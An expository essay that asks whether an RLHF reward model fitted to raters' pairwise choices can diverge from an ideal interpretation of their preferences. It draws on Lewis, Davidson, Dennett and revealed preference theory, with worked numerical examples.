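# Whether a learned reward model can diverge from the ideal interpretation of behavior

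## Reward models, comparison data and the interpretationist view of preference

A reward model is a learned function that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on records of which of two responses a person preferred, so that preferred responses tend to score higher, and then use the scores to shape how the language model answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Interpretationism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind on which a person's beliefs and preferences are the ones that the best interpretation of the person assigns. On these views, there is no further fact about what the person "really" prefers that this interpretation could miss.

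Reward modeling and the interpretationist view of preference developed separately, but both base claims about what people want on what they do. If preferences just are what the best interpretation of behavior assigns, and a reward model is itself fitted to behavior, it is not obvious what it would mean for the reward model to get somebody's preferences wrong.

Developers turned to RLHF for tasks where nobody can write down what a good result is. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows short poems about an optimistic goldfish from two chatbots. Such a poem has no answer key, unlike a question about a president's name. People can still say which poem they prefer, and picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. RLHF is now one of several stages in finishing a language model. Where a program can check an answer, developers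 also train on the result of the check. Reward models matter most for style, tone and other qualities that no program can check.

### From a choice to a score

Each comparison used to train a reward model records a prompt, two responses and which response the rater (the person making the comparison) preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that such positions can change and that it is good to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The record would be the same whether the rater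 cared about the name, the full sentence or the caution at the end.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the model that made the procedure standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank responses. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and others submitted by OpenAI's users. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine responses, which yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Two raters agreed on a pair about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high, and it matches the agreement among researchers on an earlier summarization project, but two raters still disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs.

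To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how a rater's preferences produce choices: a rater model. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate the strength of players from their wins and losses, and Bradley and Terry gave it its later form in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. In RLHF the responses take the place of the players. Write r(a) for the score of response a. Then

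P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equivalently, we can assume that the rater perceives each score with random noise added, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the option with the larger sum.

If response a scores 1.2 and response b scores 0.7, the difference is 0.5, and the model predicts that a rater picks a with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62 percent of the time. The rater picks b the other 38 percent, so a modest gap in score represents a choice that could easily have gone the other way. Equal scores would give 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent.

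In practice nobody knows the scores beforehand, so training has to find them. The developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its last layer with a small one that outputs a single number. The rest of the model turns the prompt and response into a long list of features (4,096 numbers, for one widely used model of moderate size), and the new layer in effect weighs those features. The reward model can therefore score a response that no rater has seen, and every comparison used in training affects the scores of many responses besides the two compared.

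Training then adjusts the model's parameters so as to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to minimize is the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all the pairs in the data. Take the pair above. If the rater chose a, as the scores predicted, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. If the rater chose b, it is −log 0.38, or about 0.97, and the adjustment that follows is correspondingly larger: it pulls the score of b up and the score of a down. Now imagine that a hundred raters judge this one pair, that 62 of them pick a, and that the reward model is free to set the gap without regard to any other pair. The pulls in the two directions cancel at a gap of about 0.5. The function that comes out of the whole process is the learned reward, often written r̂.

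The learned reward is an incomplete account of what people prefer, because different sets of preferences can produce the same scores. A reward gap of 0.5 between a and b fits a hundred raters who each slightly prefer a and might have chosen b, but it also fits 62 raters who firmly prefer a and 38 who firmly prefer b.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model. In rejection sampling, a related method, developers also train the language model on the highest-scoring responses.

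Rejection sampling also shows why it matters that only score differences within a prompt carry information from the raters. Lambert works through a small case of five prompts with four responses each. The best responses to the five prompts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and a developer who wants the best response to each prompt keeps those five. A developer who instead keeps the five highest scores in the whole table takes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.2 to every score under the fifth prompt would raise its best response to 0.8 and place it among the five highest. Yet the new scores would fit the comparison data exactly as well as the old ones, because the raters only compared responses to the same prompt and the change leaves every difference in the loss the same. The zero point is a convention, which Ouyang and colleagues fixed by shifting the scores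 so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The more ambitious use is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm nudges the language model toward answers that score higher. Left to itself this process can drift a long way from the model it began with and end up exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting. They maximize

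average of r(response) − τ × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution. The best system under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/τ) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. (Adding a constant to every score under a prompt drops out in the rescaling, so here at least the arbitrary zero does no harm.)

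For the earlier pair, with τ at 1, a gap of 0.5 makes a about 1.6 times as likely relative to b as it was before optimization. With τ at 0.1, the factor is e^5, or about 150, so the optimized system may almost never produce b, even though the raters' choices split 62 to 38. This follows from the objective, which rewards high scores and takes account of how contested a choice was among the raters only through the size of the gap. A small error in a score can therefore have a large effect on the system's behavior.

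Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Its loss uses the solution just described to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. The method still assumes Bradley–Terry raters and fits a score to each response, so most of what is true of a fitted reward model as an account of people's preferences also applies to this method.

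### Preferences without an inner list

Interpretationists explain preference without relying on the common picture of a list inside the mind, with behavior as evidence of what is on it. Byrne, who calls this view interpretivism, finds it in Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson and argues against it in *Interpretivism*. He states it in terms of an imagined ideal interpreter who has all the relevant non-mental facts about a person and makes no errors of reasoning. His formula concerns belief, but the equivalent for preference is that a person prefers a to b if and only if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that preference to the person. This equivalence is supposed to hold a priori, not because the interpreter happens to be good at her job.

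The interpreter has to work out the person's preferences from non-mental facts, such as movements, sounds and surroundings. Without this restriction the claim would be empty, because an interpreter whose data already included the preferences would report them correctly.

Dennett bases the view on prediction. Someone playing against a chess computer does best to treat it as an opponent with aims and beliefs, and will naturally say that it thinks it should get its queen out early. For Dennett, to have a belief is just for that belief to occur in the "best (most predictive) interpretation" of the system. Davidson starts from radical interpretation, in which an interpreter must make sense of a speaker whose language is wholly unknown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that this approach studies what people mean and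 believe from the position of others trying to understand them. Davidson holds that there is nothing more to find out about either than what a fully informed interpreter could find out.

If raters had an inner list of preferences, a reward model would be an instrument for reading it and could be wrong in the way a thermometer can. Without such a list, the reward model can be checked only against another interpretation. Dennett's wording makes this problem more pressing, because the Bradley–Terry loss measures only how well the scores predict the raters' choices. One could conclude that a reward model which predicts those choices as well as anything could is the best interpretation of the raters, and that its scores are therefore their preferences. Lambert regards reward modeling as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, a field of machine learning that tries to recover an agent's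 reward function from its behavior.

This conclusion is premature, as a detail of the InstructGPT project shows. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training data, but for the final evaluation they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers really cared about. A rater might pick the compliant answer to a dangerous request under the first policy and the refusal under the second. Anyone trying to understand her first choice would look at her instructions and conclude that she was following them, which doesn't require her to like dangerous answers. The reward model receives her choice without the reason for it and raises the score of the compliant answer. The developers may be content with that, since they set the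 policy, but the score then measures what raters choose under a policy rather than what this rater prefers.

An ideal interpretation is an interpretation of a person, but the InstructGPT reward model was a single function fitted to the choices of a whole team of raters. The raters were judging answers to prompts written mostly by other people, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a rater thought a user wanted could differ from what the user actually wanted.

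A reward model is an interpretation of behavior only in a limited sense, because it is based on a small part of what people do and converts that part into a score by one fixed rule. Can it diverge from the ideal interpretation of the raters whose choices it was trained on, and if so, at what point does it diverge?

A finite set of comparisons may leave much of the reward function undetermined. The Bradley–Terry model may also be misspecified, meaning that it misdescribes how raters choose. Under distribution shift, the reward model has to score responses unlike any the raters compared. Optimization pressure, meaning how hard developers push a system toward high learned reward, may then lead the system to produce the responses whose scores are most mistaken. For some people and some questions, there may be no single best interpretation to diverge from, for instance where a rater had no preference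 until somebody asked for one.

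## What an ideal interpreter would know and how it would decide

Anyone who claims that a reward model diverges from the ideal interpretation of its raters must explain what the ideal interpreter knows about a person and what rules she uses to infer the person's beliefs and preferences from that knowledge. Philosophers who appeal to such an interpreter disagree about both, and their critics doubt that the rules lead to a definite answer.

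Byrne's formula, that people have the beliefs and preferences an ideal interpreter would attribute to them, is trivially true if the ideal interpreter is defined as whoever gets a person's mind right. In the same way, an ideal weather forecaster never errs if "ideal" means that her forecasts come true. Byrne therefore follows the philosopher Crispin Wright in banning "whatever it takes" specifications of best opinion. An interpretationist has to describe the interpreter's evidence and powers independently of whether her verdicts are right, and only then claim that those verdicts match the facts. The ban matters for reward models too, because if "the ideal interpretation" were just another name for what the raters truly prefer, nobody could use it to learn where or why a reward model goes wrong.

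### Three accounts of the interpreter

Dennett's ideal interpreter uses the same method as ordinary people, but uses it better. The method is what Dennett calls the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as an agent with beliefs and desires rather than predicting its behavior from its physical makeup or design. Byrne pictures the ideal user of this stance as an invisible onlooker who films a person from every angle, never loses concentration and never misapplies the unspoken rules people use to interpret one another. She may use any non-mental fact that ordinary people would count as evidence, including blinking and reddening ears.

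Davidson's interpreter starts with less. She doesn't know the speaker's language, so her evidence consists of facts such as that a speaker produces the words "es regnet" when rain is falling. Which sentences a speaker accepts depends on both what the speaker means by them and what the speaker believes. Someone who accepts "es regnet" on a dry day may mean something other than that it is raining, or may mean exactly that and be wrong about the weather. Davidson concludes in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that, since the interpreter's evidence can't include detailed information about beliefs and intentions, she has to work out what the speaker means and some of what the speaker believes at the same time. To do this she applies a principle of charity, choosing the meanings that make as many of the accepted sentences as possible true. Davidson later added an earlier stage, as Hattiangadi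 and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. In this stage, the interpreter watches the speaker choose between sentences she doesn't yet understand, and uses decision theory to work out which of them the speaker accepts.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. These facts include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, and his whole physical history. They also include what depends on what, and therefore how he would behave if things were different. Lewis warns against taking the knower too seriously, because she is only a way of dramatizing the question of how far, and by what constraints, the physical facts settle the mental ones. Byrne doesn't count Lewis as an interpretivist, because Lewis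 doesn't make Karl's beliefs depend on what anybody would judge.

Lewis's version is the easiest of the three to compare with reward models. It replaces the imagined judge with a list of constraints on assigning beliefs and desires to a person. A training procedure is also a set of constraints, though on assigning scores to responses.

Byrne's main objection is also less of a problem for Lewis's version. You are walking alone in a forest and notice a rabbit in the long grass. You think "a rabbit", give no sign of having seen it, and forget it before the walk is over. You did believe there was a rabbit, because if you had met a hunter a moment later, you would have told him. But an interpreter who knows only what you actually did can't discover this, since you behaved exactly as you would have if you had missed the animal. Byrne concludes that the interpreter needs to know what people would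 have done, and that no anthropologist or ordinary observer knows nearly enough about that. He rejects interpretivism for this and other reasons. The objection is serious for Dennett and Davidson, whose interpreters are idealized versions of real people doing a real task. Lewis included facts about what people would have done in his knower's database from the start, and his knower doesn't have to resemble a real person.

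Lewis corrected himself on another point in a postscript to the paper, published in *Philosophical Papers* (1983). He had asked about Karl alone, and he now thought the question should be about Karl's kind. His example is a mass-produced pocket calculator. A certain hardware state counts as storing a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. It still counts as storing that number in a defective calculator where it has unusual effects. Likewise, Karl may believe he is a fool even though the best interpretation of Karl in isolation wouldn't include this belief, provided he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in other human beings.

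Lewis's scheme only slightly resembles pooling many raters' choices to train one reward model. It uses the whole population to determine which attitudes go with a given state, then assigns each person the attitudes that go with their own state. A pooled reward model, by contrast, gives a response the same score whoever is judging it.

### Fit, humanity and near-enough rationality

Lewis's 1974 paper has two main rules for assigning beliefs and desires to Karl, the person being interpreted. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's attitudes should give him good reasons for what he does. Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter should ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires she thinks he ought to have, with allowances for the life he has led. These allowances matter when Karl is a mistaken rater. The interpreter shouldn't credit him with a truth he has had no reason to accept, and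 she should ascribe to him the errors she would have made with his evidence and training.

Elliott says in *Radical Misinterpretation* that this paper has misled many readers into treating the two rules as independent, with one applying only to Karl's evidence and the other only to his behavior, so that the correct interpretation is the best compromise between them. Elliott reconstructs a different theory from Lewis's later papers and letters, in which principles of fit mostly determine the correct interpretation and principles of humanity settle what remains.

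Principles of fit connect attitudes to their usual causes and effects. In a simplified model that Elliott takes from Lewis, a probability function P represents a person's beliefs, and a utility function U represents how much she values each way the world might be. P(· | e) stands for her beliefs once she has taken in evidence e. Then:

The probability function P and utility function U fit a person only if, for every possible course of evidence e, she would respond with an act whose expected utility is at least as high as any alternative's, as calculated from P(· | e) and U.

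The condition covers evidence that the agent will never receive. Elliott's example is a fear of clowns, which might consist in being disposed to run away at the sight of red noses and silly shoes. If the circus never comes to town, Karl never runs, but he still has the fear. Two voters who looked only at the evidence Karl received and the things he did could not detect it.

The condition also explains why the interpreter must assign beliefs and desires together. A man who leaves home with an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect sunshine and want something to lean on. His act fits both pairs, so the interpreter cannot use it alone to work out first the belief and then the desire. The interpreter can distinguish the pairs only by what the man would do on other occasions, for instance if he heard a reliable forecast of a dry day. Lewis treated the entire system of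 beliefs and desires as the unit that has content, and left open whether it divides neatly into separate beliefs and desires.

Fit alone leaves the interpretation badly underdetermined, as Lewis emphasized. Very different pairs of P and U can fit the same dispositions equally well, because strange desires can compensate for strange beliefs. The interpreter breaks these ties with principles of humanity, which create a presumption in favor of attitudes that would be intelligible in someone who had lived this person's life. Lewis's example of an unintelligible attitude is a basic craving for a saucer of mud. The presumption also covers beliefs, so an interpreter shouldn't suppose that Karl expects all unexamined emeralds to be a different color from the examined ones.

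Both sets of principles require less than perfect rationality because Lewis takes them from common-sense psychology. He holds that the words "belief" and "desire" refer to whatever states play the roles that common-sense psychology gives them. Ordinary people know that others forget things, cut corners and fail to draw obvious conclusions. If having beliefs required meeting the standards of probability theory, nobody would have any. So the definition requires only what Lewis calls "imperfect, near-enough rationality", which the expected-utility condition above approximates.

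Elliott complains that many published critics overlook this and attribute to Lewis the view that the right interpretation makes a person as rational as possible. An interpreter who did that would over-rationalize. For example, a rater late in a long shift might skim two answers and pick the worse one. To make her choice perfectly rational, the interpreter would have to invent some unusual taste that the worse answer satisfied. The common-sense explanation is that she was tired, and the near-enough standard lets the interpreter accept it.

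### Whether the evidence settles the interpretation

One argument that the interpreter can succeed relies on representation theorems from decision theory. According to these theorems, if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function from which exactly those preferences follow by maximizing expected utility. An interpreter could then infer the person's preferences from their choices and calculate their beliefs and desires from those preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson attribute this argument to both Lewis and Davidson and consider it the best one available. They reject it, arguing that every existing theorem has at least one of three defects: it leaves the person's beliefs undetermined, it doesn't apply to ordinary people, or it requires information that the interpreter can't get.

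The theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory assumes comparatively little about a person's preferences, but those preferences fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility, so the person's beliefs remain undetermined. In an example with invented numbers, on a scale where a proposition that is bound to be true has utility zero, Karla hopes for both X and Y.

| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
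|---|---|---|
| Probability and utility of X | 0.40 and 3 | 0.64 and 1.875 |
| Probability and utility of Y | 0.50 and 1 | 0.60 and about 0.83 |
| Product for X | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Product for Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On both interpretations Karla prefers X to Y, and both can be extended to all her other preferences without disagreeing about any of them. But on the first she considers Y more likely than X, and on the second the reverse. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that there is often a plain fact about which she considers more likely. Karla may well be more confident of having a successful career and snow in Copenhagen than of having a successful career and snow in London, but you couldn't tell this from her preferences.

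Leonard Savage's theorem does yield a single probability function, but it applies to hardly anybody, because it requires Karla to have preferences about acts that produce the same outcome whatever happens. Even in a weakened version, if she thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must rank an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity goes on for another 200,000 years. It is hard to see why someone would need a view about such an act to have beliefs at all.

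James Joyce adds to Jeffrey's theory a ranking of propositions by how confident Karla is in each. This restores uniqueness, but the ranking is part of what the interpreter was supposed to discover. Richard Bradley instead adds preferences between conditionals, or "if" statements. Karla might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An observer can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice between meals would reveal her preference between the two conditionals.

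Elliott answers that Lewis never relied on the argument. An interpreter who considers Karl's evidence and what is humanly intelligible, as well as his choices, doesn't have to determine his beliefs from his preferences alone. This seems right as a defense of Lewis, but the criticism still applies to anyone who hopes to work out a mind's beliefs and desires from its choices alone.

Elliott also attacks the first step of the argument, from choices to preferences, with a case that bears on comparison data. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path and sees another cyclist coming straight at him in the same lane. He would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on and let the other rider go around him than stop. If carrying on and stopping were his only options, one would expect him to carry on. But to choose between just these two, he has to find out that he can't change lanes.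 He may infer that the other rider can't either, and stop. A person's choice among few options therefore depends partly on what she learns from there being so few. Raters always choose among few options, and seeing two bad answers to a question may persuade a rater that the question is harder than she thought.

A machine learning result is more general than the trilemma because it assumes no particular decision theory. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) divide the explanation of behavior into a reward function, which represents what an agent wants, and a planner, which represents how the agent acts on those wants, including its biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knew the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, couldn't identify the true combination from behavior alone,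 because many combinations of planner and reward produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest combination doesn't solve this problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation could be. The agent might be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what it does in each situation. It might want the opposite and be perfectly irrational, so that it always takes the action it likes least. Or it might want nothing, and its planner just produces these actions. Each explanation consists of a description of the policy plus a few fixed instructions. Any other explanation that produces the policy has to contain enough information to reconstruct it, so it can't be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is probably longer, since it also has to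 separate the agent's real wants from its biases.

The usual method of training reward models has a small version of this problem. With a factor β added, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of choosing a over b as σ(β(r(a) − r(b))). Setting β to 1 with scores r gives exactly the same probabilities as setting β to −1 with the sign of every score reversed. Comparisons therefore can't distinguish raters who tend to choose what they prefer from raters who tend to choose what they don't. Developers reasonably fix β at 1, but in doing so they assume something about the raters that they didn't learn from the data.

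Interpretationists can reply that they never meant to rely on behavior and simplicity alone, and that charity supplies what is missing. Of the absurd explanations, Lewis's condition of fit already excludes the perfectly irrational agent, since its supposed desires count against everything it does. The agent that wants nothing passes, because if all outcomes have equal utility, no alternative is ever better than the act performed. The agent that wants only to do what it does also passes. To exclude these two, the interpreter needs the principle of humanity. People who have led ordinary lives care about food, company and being told the truth, so an interpretation on which somebody cares about none of these needs very strong support. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that an observer has to bring normative assumptions that observation can't provide, since charity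 is one such assumption.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that charity is enough to settle how to interpret someone, because three people who each interpret Karla charitably, but who differ in their own desires, beliefs and evidence, will interpret her in three different ways. They add that an interpreter can't apply Lewis's principle until she knows how Karla understood her evidence and what Karla believed before receiving it, which are also mental facts. Elliott replies to the charge of circularity that experiences, beliefs, desires and options all constrain one another, so the interpreter solves for them together, like simultaneous equations, rather than in stages.

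That answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that the equations have only one solution. Lewis conjectured that only one interpretation could perfectly satisfy his 1974 principles, but Elliott notes that he gave no proof. The constraints rule out many silly interpretations but may well leave several sensible ones. If they do, Lewis would call the person's attitudes indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict. A reward model can still diverge from the ideal interpretation on any point where the remaining interpretations agree.

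### The interpreter and the reward model side by side

The table takes Lewis's version of the interpreter, with Elliott's reconstruction of the principles, and a standard reward model fitted to pairs.

| | Ideal interpreter | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Every non-mental fact about a person, including how she would behave in other circumstances | Recorded choices between pairs of responses, usually from many raters |
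| Hypotheses considered | Whole systems of belief and desire, with whatever errors her evidence and training would explain | Scoring functions that the network can represent |
| Principle linking preference to choice | She does roughly what her beliefs and desires together recommend, and both are humanly intelligible | The chance of a choice is the logistic function of the difference in scores |
| Output | That person's beliefs and desires | One number for each response to a prompt |

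The most important difference is in the second row. The interpreter can explain a choice by what the rater wants, what she believes, or both, while the reward model has only scores.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One response states flatly that it is Sydney, and the other says it is Canberra and adds that people often confuse the two. The rater picks Sydney. An interpreter would want to know more about her before deciding why. Suppose she has never checked, has heard Sydney mentioned far more often, gets annoyed when she catches a chatbot in a mistake, and would change her answer at once if somebody showed her an atlas. Then the best interpretation is that she wants accuracy but has a false belief about the capital. The principle of charity supports this interpretation, because many people would make the same error on the same evidence.

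A second rater might pick the same response for a different reason. He more or less knows that the capital is Canberra, but he strongly prefers answers that don't hedge.

The difference between them fits into one line of arithmetic. Let q be a rater's confidence that the Sydney response is the correct one, w the value the rater places on a correct answer, and t the extra value placed on a confident tone. The Sydney response has a chance q of being right and the Canberra response has a chance 1 − q, so the advantage of Sydney in the rater's eyes is

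w(2q − 1) + t.

Suppose both raters put w at 2. The first is 80 percent confident in Sydney and doesn't care about tone, so her advantage for Sydney is 2 × 0.6, or 1.2. The second is only 20 percent confident in Sydney but values the tone at 2.4, so his advantage is −1.2 + 2.4, also 1.2. If both choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, each picks Sydney 77 percent of the time, and their comparison data are indistinguishable. If both then see an atlas, q falls to zero. The first rater's advantage for Sydney becomes −2, and she picks it 12 percent of the time. The second rater's becomes 0.4, and he still picks it 60 percent of the time.

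The interpreter knows how each rater would respond to the atlas, so she can assign them different beliefs and desires. She can also write each rater's desires as a reward function that scores the responses as they actually are, leaving out the rater's mistake. That function places Canberra 2 points above Sydney for the first rater and Sydney 0.4 points above Canberra for the second.

A reward model fitted to either rater's choices places Sydney 1.2 points above Canberra. For the first rater, this reverses the correct order of the two answers. For the second, the order is right but the gap is too large, because his choices penalize only the inaccuracy he suspects, which is less than the actual inaccuracy. In both cases, the reward model predicts the recorded choices as well as any function could. A developer would need a different kind of data to tell the two raters apart, such as the choices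 they make after looking up the answer.

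## Whether a best fit to behavior can be mistaken

In the Sydney case, no function could predict the first rater's recorded choices better than the reward model fitted to them. It may seem, then, that an interpretationist can't call this reward model mistaken. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person's preferences are the ones that best fit her behavior.
2. A well-trained reward model is the best fit to her behavior.
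3. Therefore, a well-trained reward model can't be wrong about her preferences.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because "best fit to behavior" means different things in the two premises. Interpretationists who accept the first premise and developers who accept the second differ on what "behavior", "best" and "fit" each mean.

### Two meanings of "best fit to behavior"

Developers take behavior to be the choices in the comparison data, while interpretationists take it to be everything a person does and would do. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses a woman who prefers the taste of coffee but drinks tea before important meetings to keep her nerves down. Suppose observers see her only on days without a meeting. A function that always scores coffee above tea fits every choice they have seen, and more observations on such days wouldn't count against it. The function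 is still wrong about her, even on those days, because it is true of her then that she would drink tea if she had an important meeting.

Economists usually estimate a utility function from choices among some options and then use it to infer choices among the rest, according to Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, two economists Beck quotes. A reward model does the same whenever it scores a new response. The inference can fail however well the model fits the choices already observed.

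"Best" is also ambiguous. Training selects the scores with the lowest prediction loss, whereas an interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the most sense of a person, under principles such as charity. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the hypothetical example of someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer might conclude that the chooser thinks A is the better candidate, but the chooser ignores the files' contents and prefers whichever is on top. As long as the files arrive in alphabetical order, the observer's mistaken account predicts every choice.

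Their more extreme case is a man who knows what he wants but, because of some mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that gives him least of it. His choices are perfectly consistent, so a function fitted to them would predict them without error while ranking his options backwards. Rubinstein and Salant stipulate what the man really wants, which an interpretationist can't do. But an interpreter might have evidence of it, for example if he complains about what he gets, envies people who got the other thing, and thanks anyone who overrules him. If there were no such evidence in what he does, or in what he would do in any other circumstances, an interpretationist should deny that he was choosing backwards.

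For Dennett, the best interpretation is the most predictive one, but it has to predict the complaints and the thanks as well as the choices. His view therefore supports the developer less than it might seem to. On his version, the dispute over "best" is largely about how much behavior the interpretation has to predict.

An interpreter fits both beliefs and desires to behavior, while a reward model fits only scores. In Beck's example, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Scores can represent her mistake, like the first Sydney rater's, only as a preference.

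A single score can also fail to represent how a person decides even when nobody has made a mistake. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveler who first rules out any resort if another one on offer has more stars and a lower price, then chooses among the rest by a more complicated rule. Suppose resort b beats resort c on both stars and price, and the second rule favors a over b and c over a. Offered two resorts at a time, the traveler takes a over b, b over c, and c over a. Anyone who knows the rules can predict all three choices, but no set of scores can put a above b, b above c, and c above a. If the comparisons are equally frequent, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when all three scores are equal, so it gives each resort a 50% chance in every pair. Choices between pairs also don't reveal the first rule. Its effect shows up only when all three resorts are on offer, because b then rules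 out c and the traveler takes a, despite preferring c when a and c are the only options.

A reward model can have the lowest possible loss on its comparison data and still be wrong about a rater's preferences. Whether a particular model is wrong depends on the rater and the data.

### Preference as the pattern of choice

Someone can still defend the original conclusion by adopting a narrower view of preference. On a strict version of revealed preference theory, "she prefers x to y" means only that she would choose x over y in the relevant circumstances. Paul Samuelson introduced the theory to economics in 1938 because he wanted to do without utility, which economists generally thought could not be measured. As Beck recounts, later economists showed that a utility function can describe sufficiently consistent choices, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct one from a finite set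 of choices.

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) defends a strict version, on which x is better for a person than y if and only if she would choose x given the opportunity. On this reading, most of the alleged error disappears. The first rater picks Sydney over Canberra 77 percent of the time, so in that setting she prefers the Sydney answer. Her false belief helps explain this preference but doesn't make the reward model wrong about it. Likewise, the person who takes the top file does prefer candidate A when the files are in alphabetical order.

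This view is attractive because choices are most of the evidence economists have, and if preferences are patterns of choice, economists don't have to make a risky inference about what lies behind them. The theory also applies whatever is going on in people's heads. A developer who only wants to predict which of two answers people will pick on a particular screen may need nothing more.

The view is secure because it concerns something other than what the rater wanted. A blogger at Econlib (2006), otherwise critical of Gul and Pesendorfer, grants their point that results in one field can't contradict results in another if the two are about entirely different things. For example, a study of cats can't refute a theorem about prime numbers. But by the same reasoning, if "preference" means only a pattern of choice, we can't infer from a reward model's perfect fit to that pattern whether the rater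 wanted the right capital.

Even on the strict reading, error is still possible. Let r_∞ be the limit reward function, which training would converge to with unlimited comparisons from the same source. The learned reward r̂ comes from a finite data set, so it can differ from r_∞ and mispredict choices in the setting that produced the data. Even r_∞ can fail to match a pattern of choices that no set of scores could produce, as the traveler's choices show.

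Reward modeling also departs from the strictest reading in how it treats individual choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces reward modeling's assumptions back to revealed preference, but notes that machine learning researchers usually allow for noise, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Someone who identifies preference with choice can still say that the preference is the rater's long-run odds of choosing each response. But those odds may depend on how the question is asked.

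Rubinstein and Salant discuss the simple procedure of going down a list and choosing the first satisfactory option. Suppose a rater does this and finds both a long answer and a short answer satisfactory. If one interface puts the long answer on top 80 percent of the time, she picks it 80 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices and given only the text will score the long answer log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, above the short one. If another interface puts the short answer on top 80 percent of the time, a reward model fitted to the choices made there will reverse the order with an equally large gap. Each model correctly predicts the pattern of choice in its own setting.

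The strict theorist can say that the rater prefers long answers in one interface and not in the other. But then the developer can't use either score to decide what to put in a product that shows users one answer at a time. Alternatively, the theorist can treat one format as authoritative, perhaps one that randomizes the order. The natural reason to choose that format is that it stops position from distorting the results, but if preference consists only of the choices, it is hard to say what position distorts.

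Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, offers a less strict version. Thoma accepts that a theorist has to consult people's beliefs to describe their options, but still holds that preferences are patterns in behavior. According to Beck, Thoma proposes two conditions for describing an option. The description should agree with what the chooser believes about the option, provided her beliefs are consistent with one another. It should also include any feature she perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice.

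This removes the conflict between the two interfaces, because the rater consistently chooses "a satisfactory answer at the top of the screen" over "a satisfactory answer further down". It also corrects the description of the Sydney case, where the rater chooses the city she believes is the capital over the one she believes is not. But a standard reward model receives only the prompt and the response, not where the response appeared or what the rater believed about it. Its scores therefore leave out features that, by Thoma's conditions, belong to the options. So her defense of revealed preference theory allows for the error that the strict version had excluded.

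Beck objects that Thoma's second condition already relies on preferences. On Beck's account, a feature affects what someone chooses only because it matters to her, so finding the features that make a difference means finding out what her preferences track. Thoma has a fair reply, at least about method. A developer can swap the order of two answers and see whether the choices change without having any theory of the rater's motives. But the developer has to run that test, because the original comparisons don't show whether the order affected the choices.

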